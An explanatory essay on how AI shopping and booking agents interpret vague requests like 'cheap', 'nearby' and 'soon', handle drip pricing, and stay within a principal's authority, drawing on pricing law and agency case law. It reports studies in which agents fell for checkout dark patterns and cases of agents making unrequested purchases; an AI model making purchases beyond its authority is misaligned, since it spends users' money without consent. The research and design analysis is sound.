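With a threshold of $400, all ten hotels are cheap, so the listener learns nothing from the word and a guest uses it only 2% of the time. With a threshold of $60, a guest at the one hotel that qualifies would use it 99% of the time. With a threshold of $80, three hotels qualify, and a guest at any of them would say "cheap" 69% of the time. Multiplying the number of qualifying hotels by the probability that a guest says "cheap" gives 0.18 for $400, 0.99 for $60 and 2.08 for $80, the highest of the ten scores.

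| Price | Chance that this price counts as cheap | Chance that the friend paid this price |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 100% | 36% |
| $75 | 90% | 26% |
| $80 | 71% | 17% |
| $95 | 49% | 10% |
| $110 | 32% | 5% |
| $120 | 21% | 3% |
| $150 | 13% | 2% |
| $180 | 8% | 1% |
| $240 | 4% | Under 1% |
| $400 | 2% | Under 1% |

The friend's remark lowers the listener's average estimate of the price from $151 to about $79. The middle column is more useful for a booking request, because the traveller hasn't stayed anywhere yet and the agent needs to know which hotels would satisfy her. A limit of $100 treats the 49% chance for the $95 hotel as a certainty and the 32% chance for the $110 hotel as zero. An agent that kept the probabilities could still offer the $110 hotel if it were much better in other ways.

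The model's weak point is the penalty for saying "cheap". Xiang and colleagues note that no theory fully predicts its value, so researchers fit it to their data. Stanford SOIL's *Fixing free parameters*, a programming tutorial that applies the model to the prices of goods such as laptops and sweaters, includes an exercise on what happens when the penalty for saying "expensive" increases. In the hotel example, doubling the penalty reduces the chance that $95 counts as cheap from 49% to 9%. The model explains why the threshold moves with the comparison class, but a developer can't use it to decide where to set the price filter.

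### How people judge "expensive" and "cheap"

Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, used a version of this model to explain why "extremely expensive" suggests a higher price than "very expensive". They proposed that listeners infer a more extreme price when a speaker makes the effort to use a longer or rarer adverb, even though the adverb adds no literal meaning.

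Researchers asked 30 Americans, one of whom they later excluded, to guess the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers from phrases with 40 different adverbs. Longer and rarer adverbs produced higher guesses. For a word of average rarity, each extra syllable raised the guessed price by about 9% on average. But length and rarity together explained only 1.5% of the variation in the guesses. Adding differences between participants and between products brought this to 72%. An agent would therefore learn more from who is asking and which product they want than from whether they wrote "very" or "extremely".

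Xiang and colleagues tested the Bayesian approach on words such as "tall", "bent" and "straight", using pictures of objects like candles and nails. They asked people whether a sentence was true of an object, and what the sentence told them about it. The models predicted what people inferred from a sentence better than whether they judged it true, and did better still when the researchers supplied thresholds from a theory like Kennedy's. Deciding whether a $110 room satisfies a request for a cheap hotel is closer to judging whether a sentence is true, the task the models predicted less well.

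The models also depend on what people expect before they hear the word, and those expectations were hard to measure. When 97 people chose the most likely object from each set of five pictures, their answers differed sensibly between kinds of object. When people rated each object with a slider instead, the ratings were nearly uniform. A booking agent has an easier task because it can read the actual prices from the search results.

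Bainbridge, in *Name your price*, reports on surveys by Bert Weijters, Elke Cabooter and Hans Baumgartner of Dutch-speaking consumers about hotels, beer and music. People took "cheap" to mean a lower price than "not expensive", and the word could also suggest poor quality. "Not cheap" meant much the same as "expensive". A traveller who writes "nothing too expensive" is therefore probably asking for a mid-range price, and an agent that searches for "cheap hotels" has changed her request.

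### Language models and vague words

Language models may be better at ranking things than at assigning them values. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) tested seven models on the positions of political parties in Japan and South Korea. The models did two and a half times as well as the best fixed answer when ordering four parties, but worse than a fixed answer when placing one party on the same scale. Supplying the actual values raised their scores to near the maximum, so their errors came from missing numbers rather than from misreading the scale. The paper suggests that this is because people write far more comparisons than measurements. If hotels are similar, a model may correctly rank Zurich as more expensive than Lisbon but be unable to estimate the price of a cheap room in either. In that case, an agent should search before deciding what "cheap" means.

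Two agents may also turn the same word into different numbers. Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to convert eleven expressions of probability into numbers. The models broadly reproduced the human pattern but gave higher numbers than people do for negative words such as "unlikely". Asking for an explanation made each model more consistent but increased the differences between models. An agent that explains its price limit may therefore be more predictable, but another agent with an equally good explanation could choose a different limit.

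Models may also understate differences of degree. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), Claude Haiku converted ten intensity words into numerical allocations and tended to give different words similar allocations. An agent that does this would treat "slightly cheaper" and "much cheaper" too similarly. The study had no human participants, though, and people may do the same.

*VAQUUM* (2025) compared how people and models that can read images judge vague statements about the number of objects in a picture. The models' judgements resembled people's to some extent, but how closely depended on the method of testing.

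*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), the study closest to the case of hotel prices, compared models with 40 people on scales from 0 to 100, including one from cheap to expensive. But an agent that places a request at 20 on such a scale must still choose a comparison class before it has a price in dollars.

### Nearby

A nearby café might be 200 metres away and a nearby airport 30 kilometres away, so "nearby" needs a comparison class too. People also measure nearness on several scales, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with "cheap". Three invented hotels show how these scales can conflict.

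| Hotel | Distance to the conference | Journey | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 600 metres | 7 minutes' walk down, 16 back up | Climb of 90 metres |
| Park | 900 metres | 11 minutes' walk | Unlit path at night |
| Metro | 4 kilometres | 9 minutes by train | 48 minutes' walk after the last train |

An agent that searches within one kilometre finds Hill and Park but not Metro. Measured by travel time, Hill is nearest in the morning and Metro is second, but on the way back Metro is quickest and Hill is slowest. The climb may rule out Hill for a traveller who uses a wheelchair or has a heavy suitcase. A traveller who expects to leave the conference dinner alone at eleven may prefer Metro, provided the trains are still running.

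The agent can look up the distance, the slope and the timetable. Safety is harder to judge, because it depends on the route, the hour and the person, and reviewers may call a district unsafe only because it is poor. If the agent silently removes such districts from its search, the traveller can't object. The agent would do better to report what it found, such as "The walk back crosses a park with no street lights."

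The agent can usually avoid choosing a single measure of "nearby". If one hotel is close by every measure, it satisfies any sensible reading of the word. If a hotel is close by some measures but not others, the agent should give the journey time and the means of transport, because "600 metres away" doesn't account for hills.

### Soon

How long "soon" means depends on the kind of event. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) makes this point about vague time expressions in general and models their meaning as a combination of the expression and the type of event. Someone who wants nappies soon probably means today or tomorrow. Someone who wants a dental check-up soon may be happy with an appointment in two weeks, if the usual wait is six. With a toothache, two weeks is too long, even though the word and the dentist's availability are the same.

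A delivery is rarely too soon if someone is home to receive it or the courier can leave it at the door, but an appointment can be. If a dentist has a free slot in twenty minutes and the patient is forty minutes away, an agent that books the earliest slot makes the same mistake as one that books the lowest price. "Soon" for an appointment means soon after the patient can get there, so the agent needs her calendar and location as well as the dentist's.

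A faster option may also cost more. If free delivery takes two days and same-day delivery costs $12, a shopper who asks for an item "soon" hasn't clearly agreed to the fee. The request is more likely to cover the fee when a parent is down to the last nappy than when someone is buying a desk lamp. When the agent can't tell, it can give the user both options with their dates and prices.

### Asking for a number

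The obvious way to settle a threshold is to ask the user. A shopping agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) has instructions to do so whenever a task involves subjective preferences, which would cover almost every request for something cheap. It also has instructions to buy a product only if every listed feature matches what the user wants.

Asking "What is your maximum price?" works well if the principal has one. A traveller whose employer pays up to $180 a night can answer at once.

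If the agent asks a traveller for a price limit and she has none in mind, she may make one up to be helpful. She says "$100, I suppose", without knowing what hotels in Chicago cost. The agent then treats $100 as a firm limit and rejects the $110 hotel across the street from the conference. The traveller supplied the limit herself, so it is no longer a silent assumption, but the result is just as bad. The mistake may even be harder to correct, because the agent can point to her answer.

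A person who feels obliged to answer an unnecessary question may state a limit they don't have. Tests with simulated users can miss this problem. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a language model plays a shopper and answers a shopping assistant's questions. If the assistant asks about a requirement the shopper doesn't have, the shopper must reply that it has no preference, so the question wastes a turn but never produces a false limit.

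An agent can ask, "Is there a price you can't go above?", which makes it easier for the traveller to say honestly that there isn't one. It can also search before it asks, since it can see prices that she can't. "Rooms that night cost from $60 to $400. The $75 one is a short walk away, and the $110 one is across the street. Which would you prefer?" She can answer this without deciding what counts as cheap, and people often form their preferences only when they see the options. If she picks the $110 room, the agent learns that she would pay $35 more to be closer on this trip, but not that $110 is her limit, and it shouldn't save that price as her idea of cheap.

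## The cheapest option when fees appear late

An agent asked for the "cheapest" room doesn't have to decide how low a price counts as cheap, but it does have to know which prices to compare. A site may list a room at one price and charge more for it at the checkout.

*Unfair commercial practices* (2025), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes two ways sellers obscure a price. In drip pricing, the seller shows a headline price and adds mandatory charges as the customer moves towards payment. In partitioned pricing, the seller lists the parts of a price, such as £50 plus a £1 booking fee, without giving the sum. An agent that reads carefully can add up a partitioned price, but it can't add up a dripped price until the later charges appear.

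### Unavoidable, optional and needed

A charge such as a hotel's compulsory cleaning fee or a car hire company's pick-up fee is mandatory if nobody can buy the product without paying it. The CMA counts a charge as mandatory even if the seller calls it an extra service, or if customers could avoid it by paying for a membership. In one of its examples, a booking site advertises five nights for two people at £500. A resort fee of £20 per person per night and a cleaning fee of £100 bring the price to £800.

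The CMA distinguishes the total price, which includes only unavoidable charges, from the final price, which also includes the options a particular customer chooses. Flowers in a hotel room and a checked bag on a flight are both optional, but most guests will decline the flowers, while a traveller moving abroad for a year will need the bag. An agent looking for the cheapest flight should compare final prices that include only the extras its user needs.

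### Three hotels

Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest of three similar hotels.

| Hotel | Headline price | Mandatory fees | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | $50 | $140 |
| B | $110 | $10 | $120 |
| C | $118 | None | $118 |

Hotel A has the lowest headline price, followed by B and then C, but the fees reverse that order. If the site adds the fees only on each hotel's checkout page, an agent looking for the cheapest hotel will choose A unless it opens those pages and compares the totals.

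| Last page the agent reads | Prices it compares | Hotel it chooses | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | $90, $110, $118 | A | $22 |
| A's checkout | $140, $110, $118 | B | $2 |
| B's checkout | $140, $120, $118 | C | None |

The agent books A, the most expensive of the three, only if it stops before reading A's checkout page or sees the $140 total there and pays anyway. An agent that stops after reading B's checkout page and books C chooses correctly, but only by luck, because it doesn't yet know that C has no fees. If C had a $15 fee, it would cost $133 and B would be cheapest.

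The agent can find the lowest total without opening every checkout in the city. It can open them in order of headline price and stop when the lowest total it has found is no higher than the next headline price. The remaining hotels can't be cheaper unless a checkout reduces the headline price, as a members' discount would. In this example, the agent has to open all three checkouts, but it can ignore a fourth hotel listed at $125.

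If the site used partitioned pricing and listed hotel A at "$90 + $50 fees", the agent would have all the information it needed on the results page. It could still book A if it clicked "sort by lowest price" and the site sorted by the $90.

### What late fees did at StubHub

People make similar mistakes, even though they see the full price before they pay. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2021) analyses an experiment by StubHub, an event ticket resale site. StubHub had shown full prices upfront since January 2014. In late August 2015, it randomly assigned half of its American visitors to see prices without fees until the checkout. The buyer's fee was 15% of the ticket price, plus any shipping and handling. Several million people visited during the experiment.

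Visitors who saw the fees late spent almost 21% more on average than those who saw them from the start, and were 14.1% more likely to buy at least one ticket. Among visitors who bought tickets, those who saw the fees late spent 5.4% more and were more likely to choose seats in the front rows.

Many people objected to the fee when it appeared. In the late-fee group, 18.5% of those who reached the checkout bought, compared with 33.4% in the other group. But late fees had brought so many more people to the checkout that sales still rose.

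Surprise explains part of this, since a visitor who doesn't expect a fee will choose a ticket that costs more than she realises. But it can't explain everything, because late fees still raised spending by about 15% among people who had visited the site at least ten times before. Blake and colleagues also point to the effort of comparing tickets. A buyer who went back to look for a cheaper seat again saw prices without fees, so she had to work out the fee herself or go through another checkout. Fewer than a quarter of the late-fee group went back from checkout to the listings.

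Blake and colleagues discuss a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More people started a purchase, but more abandoned it, so the study found no overall effect. The researchers argued that revealing fees late should matter less online, where leaving a checkout takes one click. StubHub's customers could leave just as easily, but they had many tickets to compare, which may be why the results differ.

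An agent may not share a person's reluctance to give up a seat it has already picked, but it has the same trouble comparing prices. Late fees change the ranking only when they differ between sellers, as they do for the three hotels. If every ticket carries the same 15% fee, the agent would still find the cheapest one but could exceed a budget, since a $90 ticket costs $103.50 with the fee.

### Cheapest with what?

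An agent that books hotel A has read "cheapest" literally, because A has the lowest price on the results page. The request is also underspecified, because it leaves open what the price has to cover. For example, A's $50 fee might include parking, while B and C charge $30 for it, and only B might offer free cancellation.

| Traveller | A | B | C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives by train | $140 | $120 | $118 | C |
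| Arrives by car | $140 | $150 | $148 | A |
| Arrives by train, with a 10% chance of cancelling | $140 | $108 | $118 | B |

The last row shows averages. The traveller pays $120 for B nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of $108. B is cheaper than C on average for anyone whose chance of cancelling is above 1 in 60.

So each of the three hotels is the cheapest for some travellers, and even ranking them by total price doesn't suit everyone. The same applies to a flight with or without a bag, and to a $20 kettle with $8 delivery compared with a $25 kettle with free delivery. The agent may be able to tell which charges apply from the principal's calendar or earlier messages. If it can't, it can report what the price covers: "C is cheapest at $118 in total. That doesn't include parking, and you can't get a refund if you cancel."

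### The cost of checking

Finding the total price takes effort and sometimes requires access that the agent doesn't have. StubHub customers who were shown fees late reached a login step before they saw the full price. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) estimated that its rule against hidden fees would save consumers up to 53 million hours a year of searching for the total price of event tickets and short stays.

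Flights can be harder. Afar notes that a fare can expire while an agent is still working, and that automated searches can tie up seats other travellers want. Some airlines also restrict agents. United announced in November 2026 that it was blocking AI agents from booking. Delta and Southwest allow approved agents but require the traveller to sign in and finish the checkout.

To compare three totals, an agent may have to prepare three nearly complete orders and abandon at least two. Each time, it is one click away from an unwanted purchase, like the eggs that Operator bought.

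Some checks also save more than others. For the train traveller, opening A's checkout saves $20, because the agent switches from A to B. The remaining checks save only $2. The agent should still do them if it can do so in the background, but if the traveller has to find a password for each hotel, she might rather pay the extra $2.

In Afar's test of a flight to Cancún, Muse found a lower fare than the much slower Gemini agent, which suggests that a longer search doesn't always find a better price. Google's AI Mode found the same fare as Muse in less than ten seconds, though it left the booking to the writer. But the writer had asked the Gemini agent for a nonstop flight, and Muse mentioned a cheaper option with a tight layover, so the fares may not have been for equivalent flights. Afar also doesn't report whether the fares included bags. An informal trial by one writer on one route isn't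 enough to rank the three tools.

### Agents at a manipulative checkout

At checkout, an agent may find items in the basket that nobody ordered. Designers call this a dark pattern, meaning an interface that steers people into choices they didn't intend to make. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested agents on 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on copies of real ones. In a typical task, the user wants a bouquet for under $30 and the site has already ticked a box for premium shipping.

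The category closest to hidden fees is "sneaking", which includes late charges, items the site adds to the basket and preselected extras. Other dark patterns included false urgency and misleading buttons. The table gives the results on the generated sites.

| Who did the task | Fell for sneaking | Fell for dark patterns of all kinds | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Magnitude | 86.2% | 68.3% | 20.8% |
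| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 78.5% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.9% | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.8% | 75.6% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 70.8% | 26.2% |
| o3 with Browser-Use | 50.0% | 59.6% | 36.5% |
| People | 54.5% | 31.0% | 81.0% |

Without the dark patterns, every agent completed at least 98% of the tasks, so the websites themselves were not too difficult. People did much better than agents overall, but they fell for sneaking more often than for any other category of dark pattern. GPT-5 and o3 were close enough to people on sneaking that the differences could be due to chance.

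These rates probably overstate the danger of an ordinary checkout, because the researchers' software used an agent's attempt at the task to make each trick harder to avoid. On the copies of real sites, the agents still fell for dark patterns of all kinds 55% to 71% of the time, compared with 33% for people. Cuvin and colleagues also made every trick avoidable, so the results apply more to preselected extras than to fees that nobody can decline.

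A shopper can avoid a mandatory fee only by buying something else or nothing at all. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) includes a few tasks of this kind. In one, a clause about sharing data was buried in the terms, and the right response was to abandon the task. An agent that measures success only by completing the order will never abandon it.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, found a lower rate. They built a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal with 14 dark patterns that could be switched on or off. One added a warranty to the basket whenever the agent added a product. When a single pattern was on, six agents, tested with three language models, fell for it 41% of the time on average. The agents best at completing tasks were also the most vulnerable, perhaps partly because an agent that never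 reaches the checkout can't buy the warranty.

Warning the agents helped only somewhat. In the study by Ersoy and colleagues, the best prompts gave step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular trick and reduced susceptibility by about 32% on average. A shopper can't write such instructions for a trick she hasn't seen. Cuvin and colleagues found that neither warnings in the prompt nor a second model acting as a guard worked consistently. They also report that larger models and more reasoning made agents more vulnerable, although GPT-5 did better than the older GPT-4o in their main comparison.

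The agents in both studies ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so agents in late 2026 may do better or worse. With any model, a developer could have the agent check the basket before payment and remove or report any line that doesn't match something in the request. This would catch the warranty and the premium shipping, but not an inflated price for the bouquet.

### What sellers must show

In the United States, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) bans hidden mandatory fees for live-event tickets and short-term lodging. It took effect on 12 May 2025 and also covers resellers, travel agents and other third-party platforms, according to the FTC's guide for businesses. The FTC first proposed a rule for the whole economy but narrowed it to these two sectors, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Releases Narrowed Junk Fees Rule for Ticketing and Lodging* explains. Sellers may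 leave government charges, shipping and optional extras out of the total price, according to the law firm Reed Smith, but must disclose them before the customer agrees to pay.

If hotel A is in the United States and the $50 fee is a resort fee, the hotel must now advertise the room at $140. An agent that read only the search results would then rank the three hotels correctly. U.S. airlines have had to advertise prices that include mandatory fees since 2012.

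Britain's rules are broader. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires sellers in general to give the total price whenever they advertise a product with a price. Under the CMA's guidance, that total includes local taxes and resort fees, even if the guest pays them on arrival. Drip pricing is illegal whether or not it changes what the customer decides, according to Mondaq's *CMA Launches Three Further Drip Pricing Investigations Under The DMCC Act*.

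The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover without going to court. Since April 2025 it has opened cases against 23 businesses, imposed more than £12 million in fines and secured about £2.3 million in refunds, according to Mayer Brown's *The Price Customers See Upfront Should Be The Price They Pay* (2026). It fined the AA and BSM driving schools £4.2 million for leaving a £3 booking fee out of their prices. StubHub UK had to refund more than 50,000 customers, at about £10 per transaction according to the CMA.

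The CMA also acts against preselected extras. It fined the retailer Marks Electrical £720,000 for opting customers into additional charges without their express consent, according to Lewis Silkin's *Another costly penalty as CMA continues its drip pricing crackdown* (2026).

Several travel and ticket cases are still open. In November 2026 the CMA (2026) provisionally found that the ticket site viagogo had added taxes and booking fees late. Viagogo can still contest the finding. According to Gowling WLG's *Final Call For Hidden Fees* (2026), the CMA is also investigating whether the travel site Secret Escapes includes resort fees and local taxes in its prices, but has not reached a conclusion.

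The EU's Air Services Regulation of 2008 requires advertised prices for flights from EU airports to include all unavoidable and foreseeable taxes, charges and fees. Airlines must show optional extras clearly at the start of the booking, and the customer has to opt in to them.

| Charge | US hotels | British sellers | Flights from the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory booking or resort fee | In the advertised price | In the advertised price | In the advertised price |
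| Government tax on the purchase | May come later, before the customer agrees to pay | In the advertised price | In the advertised price |
| Optional extra | Separate | Separate | Separate, and the customer must opt in |

### Traps that remain legal

A seller that follows all these rules can still mislead an agent that compares only advertised prices, mainly because those prices can leave out extras that the buyer needs. An airline can advertise a fare without a checked bag because many passengers don't want one. If a passenger needs a bag, the agent has to add its price to every fare before ranking them. British law goes a little further in that once a seller knows what a customer wants, it should show the price of that product. A shopper who filters baby clothes by size, for example, shouldn't see the price of a smaller size. But this helps only if the agent has told the site that the passenger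 needs a bag.

American hotel taxes can still appear late in a booking. They seldom change which hotel in a city is cheapest, since nearby hotels usually have similar tax rates, but they can push the price over a spending limit. With a 15% tax, a $165 room costs $189.75, which is too much for a traveller whose employer pays up to $180. The FTC's fee rule also doesn't cover grocery delivery, so it doesn't apply to a service or bag fee that appears at checkout, though other laws against deception may.

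In Britain, a seller that can't reasonably calculate the whole price in advance may give part of it and explain, equally prominently, how to work out the rest, which the agent then has to do. A hotel can also advertise rooms "from" a price that is realistic for the advertised dates, so an agent that copies the figure may be quoting a smaller room than its principal needs. Refundable deposits don't count towards the total, but a hotel that holds £200 on a guest's card may leave her unable to pay for dinner.

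Two lawful prices can also be misleading when compared. Suppose an American site lists a room at $118 before a 15% tax, and a British site lists a similar room in the same city at the equivalent of $130 with tax included. The $118 room costs $135.70 after tax, so an agent that compares the advertised prices will choose the more expensive room.

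## Which reading of an instruction is authorised

A traveller who gets the wrong hotel may say she never authorised the booking, and the company behind the agent may reply that her instruction did authorise it. Courts have long settled similar disputes about human agents, such as brokers and bankers, who also work from short instructions. The courts' rules don't apply directly to software, but they show how to choose between two readings of an order and how to decide who should bear the loss.

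### The test for a human agent

American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Under section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2024), an agent has authority to do what the principal asks for or implies, plus anything necessary or incidental to her objectives. The agent must interpret both her words and her objectives reasonably.

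If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning counts, even if most people use the word differently. Suppose a travel agent knows from earlier trips that a customer never uses "next Friday" to mean the coming Friday. If she asks for "next Friday", he has no authority to book the coming Friday, even if he would have for a stranger. If he doesn't know what she means, he has to read her words as a reasonable person in his position would, taking account of the context, anything he has notice of and his duty of loyalty to her.

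An agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a games console. In another example from Open Casebook, an assistant who bought his boss a $5 coffee probably had no authority to do so, because he relied on a magazine article instead of anything the boss said or did. The agent that bought a second snowboard had slightly better grounds, since its principal had mentioned skiing.

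Under the test in section 2.02, an agent can also have authority for one effect of an act but not another. A photographer lets his business manager endorse and deposit cheques, and she understands that she may not bind him in any other way. One cheque has a line on the back stating that endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine that sent it. She may deposit cheques but has no authority to give up his claims. Similarly, permission to book a room doesn't cover joining a paid membership scheme on the same checkout page.

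Software is not a legal agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another under the other's control, and a program is not a person and can't agree to anything in this sense. Stern and Greenwood warn in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that the company providing the program might be a legal agent with a duty of loyalty to the customer. For the program, section 2.02 is only a standard of comparison, but it is useful because it describes what a competent human assistant would have understood.

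### An order for 500 tons of sugar

The classic case on ambiguous instructions is *Ireland v Livingston*, decided in 1872 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Joseph Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, asked George Ireland's firm in Mauritius to buy and ship him 500 tons of sugar, up to a maximum price. He added that 50 tons more or less didn't matter if it helped the firm get a suitable vessel. The firm shipped about 400 tons in one vessel, and Livingston refused to accept it.

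Livingston argued that he had ordered a single shipload of 450 to 550 tons of sugar, so the firm's 400 tons was too little. His mention of "a suitable vessel" supports this. The firm argued that it could send the sugar in several shipments, of which this was the first. Nothing in the order expressly ruled that out. The firm won at first, lost on appeal and then won in the House of Lords.

The Lords held that the order could reasonably be read either way and that the firm had honestly acted on one of those readings, so Livingston had to take the sugar, whatever he had privately meant. A New York court repeated the rule in *Kinnear v. Powell* (1893), requiring that the agent act in good faith and that the words permit the agent's reading.

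This rule puts the risk of unclear wording on the person who chose the words. If a human travel agent honestly took "next Friday" to mean the coming Friday, the traveller would have trouble disowning the booking. But the rule wouldn't help an agent who booked a room for two adults after the traveller wrote "Book me a hotel", since nothing in those words suggests a second guest.

### When the agent has to ask

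A letter from Mauritius to Liverpool took weeks, so it was hardly practical for the firm to wait for Livingston to explain what he meant. Later judges expected more of agents who could get a quick answer. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Robert Goff observed that an agent given an instruction that is obviously ambiguous on its face may well have to clarify it before acting, if time permits. At the time, agents could ask by telephone or telex. An AI agent can send a question in a second, but it may have to wait for a reply if its principal is asleep.

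In the UK Supreme Court judgment *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, Leggatt (2023) quotes Goff and treats his remark as a limit on the rule in *Ireland v Livingston*. An agent can rely on an honest reading only if it was reasonable to do so without asking for clarification. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Philipp v Barclays Bank, the Quincecare duty and APP fraud*, a bank may be liable if it fails to clarify objectively ambiguous instructions. An agent therefore can't excuse itself by saying it didn't notice an ambiguity that a competent agent would have noticed.

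Judges can still disagree about when an agent should ask. In a 1926 case, a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have suspected a mistake and asked him. The House of Lords accepted that a bank has a duty of care in such cases, but found that this bank hadn't breached it. A traveller who asks for a room on "Friday 12 November 2026" creates a similar problem, because the 12th is a Thursday. An AI agent can check the date instantly, so it has little excuse for not asking which day the traveller means.

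In *Philipp*, fraudsters tricked a couple into sending £700,000 abroad. The bank telephoned the wife before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. The court held that the bank had no duty to question an instruction its customer had clearly given. Leggatt explains that a bank must follow its instructions strictly where they specify what to do, and use reasonable care where they leave it a choice.

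A shopping agent should be more willing than a bank to question an odd order, such as one for 100 lemons. Leggatt's distinction still suits shopping well. The agent should not replace a date the principal has specified with one it thinks is better, but it must choose a hotel with care if she has left that choice open.

### Generous about details, strict about money

Section 2.02 applies the same test to an agent's choice of hotel and to its decision to pay. For AI agents there is a case for an asymmetric rule, under which the agent reads the principal's purpose generously when it chooses details but reads her permission to spend narrowly. The argument has four premises:

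1. People leave out details because they expect the agent to work them out from the purpose.
2. The wording usually shows whether the agent may spend money.
3. An unwanted purchase is harder to put right than a delayed one.
4. The agent can ask for permission at little cost.

Someone who asks an agent to find a hotel, get milk or book a flight for a 2 p.m. meeting expects it to use common sense about the rest. With "get" and "book", however, choosing details also means choosing what to spend. A refundable room might cost $30 more, and a room nearer the conference $60 more, and both would serve the traveller's purpose. The instruction therefore has to be read narrowly on how much to spend as well as on whether to pay, or the agent could spend freely while claiming only to fill in details.

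The second premise works best for "find", which gives no permission to buy, as the egg purchase showed. "Get" is less reliable, because "Get me a desk lamp" sounds like an order while "Get me some prices for desk lamps" plainly isn't one. "Book" allows the agent to make a commitment, but the size of that commitment depends on what people normally book in that way. Diners seldom pay for a table in advance, so "book a table" doesn't clearly cover a restaurant that demands $200 upfront.

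Whether a delay does less harm than a purchase depends more on the terms of the purchase than on the verb in the instruction. If the instruction says "find", not buying does no harm, because the principal never asked for a purchase. If it says "get", waiting may leave a parent without nappies tonight. If it says "book", the last room in the city may be taken while the agent waits for approval, whereas a room with free cancellation is easy to give up later. The third premise therefore justifies strictness about non-refundable purchases much more than about refundable ones.

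Asking the principal is least trouble when the instruction is to "find" something, since the agent has to report what it found anyway. One approval before booking a $400 trip isn't much trouble. But if the agent asks for approval thirty times after being told to "get the usual groceries", the principal might as well do the shopping herself. She can avoid this by approving the whole basket at once or by giving permission in advance, up to a limit.

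An agent that reads instructions narrowly should still be able to make some purchases without separate approval. "Get" and "book" normally permit it to buy the thing named, at an ordinary price and on ordinary terms. They don't permit extras, unusual commitments or a price the principal would find surprising. Section 2.02 would give a human agent similar authority, to buy the petrol but not the console.

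The two rules differ mainly in doubtful cases, where a human agent may act on any reasonable reading but the asymmetric rule requires software to stop before paying. The arguments for literal reading, that it is predictable and easy to check, are strongest here because a principal needs to know in advance when her money can be spent. She also can't sue a program for reading her instruction unreasonably, as she could a human agent. There would be less reason for the stricter rule if the company behind the program reliably compensated her for its mistakes.

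### Who pays for a wrong reading

Mastercard's *agentic commerce standards* says the company is still working out with its partners whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the user should bear the cost when an agent buys the wrong underwear. Meanwhile, some companies have written their own rules.

Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), which the American retailer updated on 22 March, cover AI agents that both Target and the customer have approved. The customer may let such an agent fill carts, place orders and start returns, within limits she chooses. Anything the agent does within those limits counts as authorised by her, and she is responsible for reviewing its activity and reporting any that exceeds them. Target expressly does not guarantee that the agent will do exactly what she intends.

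Target's terms treat as authorised any purchase by an agent "that you have authorized", a phrase that could describe either the agent or the purchase. If it describes the agent, the customer has accepted everything the agent buys. Elsewhere, Target promises to judge disputes by the permissions in effect at the time, the evidence of authorisation and the law, which suggests a narrower meaning.

Under either meaning, permission to place orders covers a wrong order. If a customer asks for a cheap kettle and the agent buys one for $60, the purchase counts as hers under the terms. She can probably return it, though. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that, according to a Target spokesperson, purchases through Google's Gemini would remain eligible for returns under the usual policy.

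In April 2026 American Express promised to bear some of these losses itself, announcing that it would "in the future" protect customers from charges caused by an agent's error. *The next generation of commerce*, from American Express, sets out the conditions for American cards. The agent must be on the company's register and must send it a record of the purchase the customer approved, which the company calls the purchase intent. The customer must first try to return the item, where that is possible. The protection then covers the full price and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error.

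American Express counts a purchase that deviates from the approved intent as an error, so a $60 kettle would qualify if the customer had approved a limit of $40. But it may reject a claim if the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. "Cheap" would probably fail for the same reason. Silent assumptions may also fall outside the cover, because a room for two adults doesn't deviate from a record that doesn't mention the number of guests. If the customer only asked the agent to find a kettle, she may never have approved a purchase intent, and would then have to dispute the charge in the ordinary way.

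Section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have enacted, lets a person undo certain mistaken transactions if the automated system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. Stern and Greenwood point out that a contract can't take this right away. They advise companies to let customers review purchases before they become final, and add that a customer who had the chance to correct an error but didn't has arguably adopted the purchase.

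This may offer little protection to someone whose own agent misread her instruction. The section covers errors an individual makes when dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 1 on a shop's website. A court would have to decide whether an AI agent's mistake counts as its user's error, and whether the user was dealing with the shop's system or the agent company's. Stern and Greenwood call the law in this area largely untested.

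They also consider the older contract rules on mistake, using the example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. She might escape the contract if the French hotel had reason to know of the mistake, perhaps because the agent mentioned the Texas conference in the reservation note. But she would also have to show that using an agent didn't mean she had accepted the risk of such errors, and nobody yet knows how courts will decide that.

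### What a signed mandate proves

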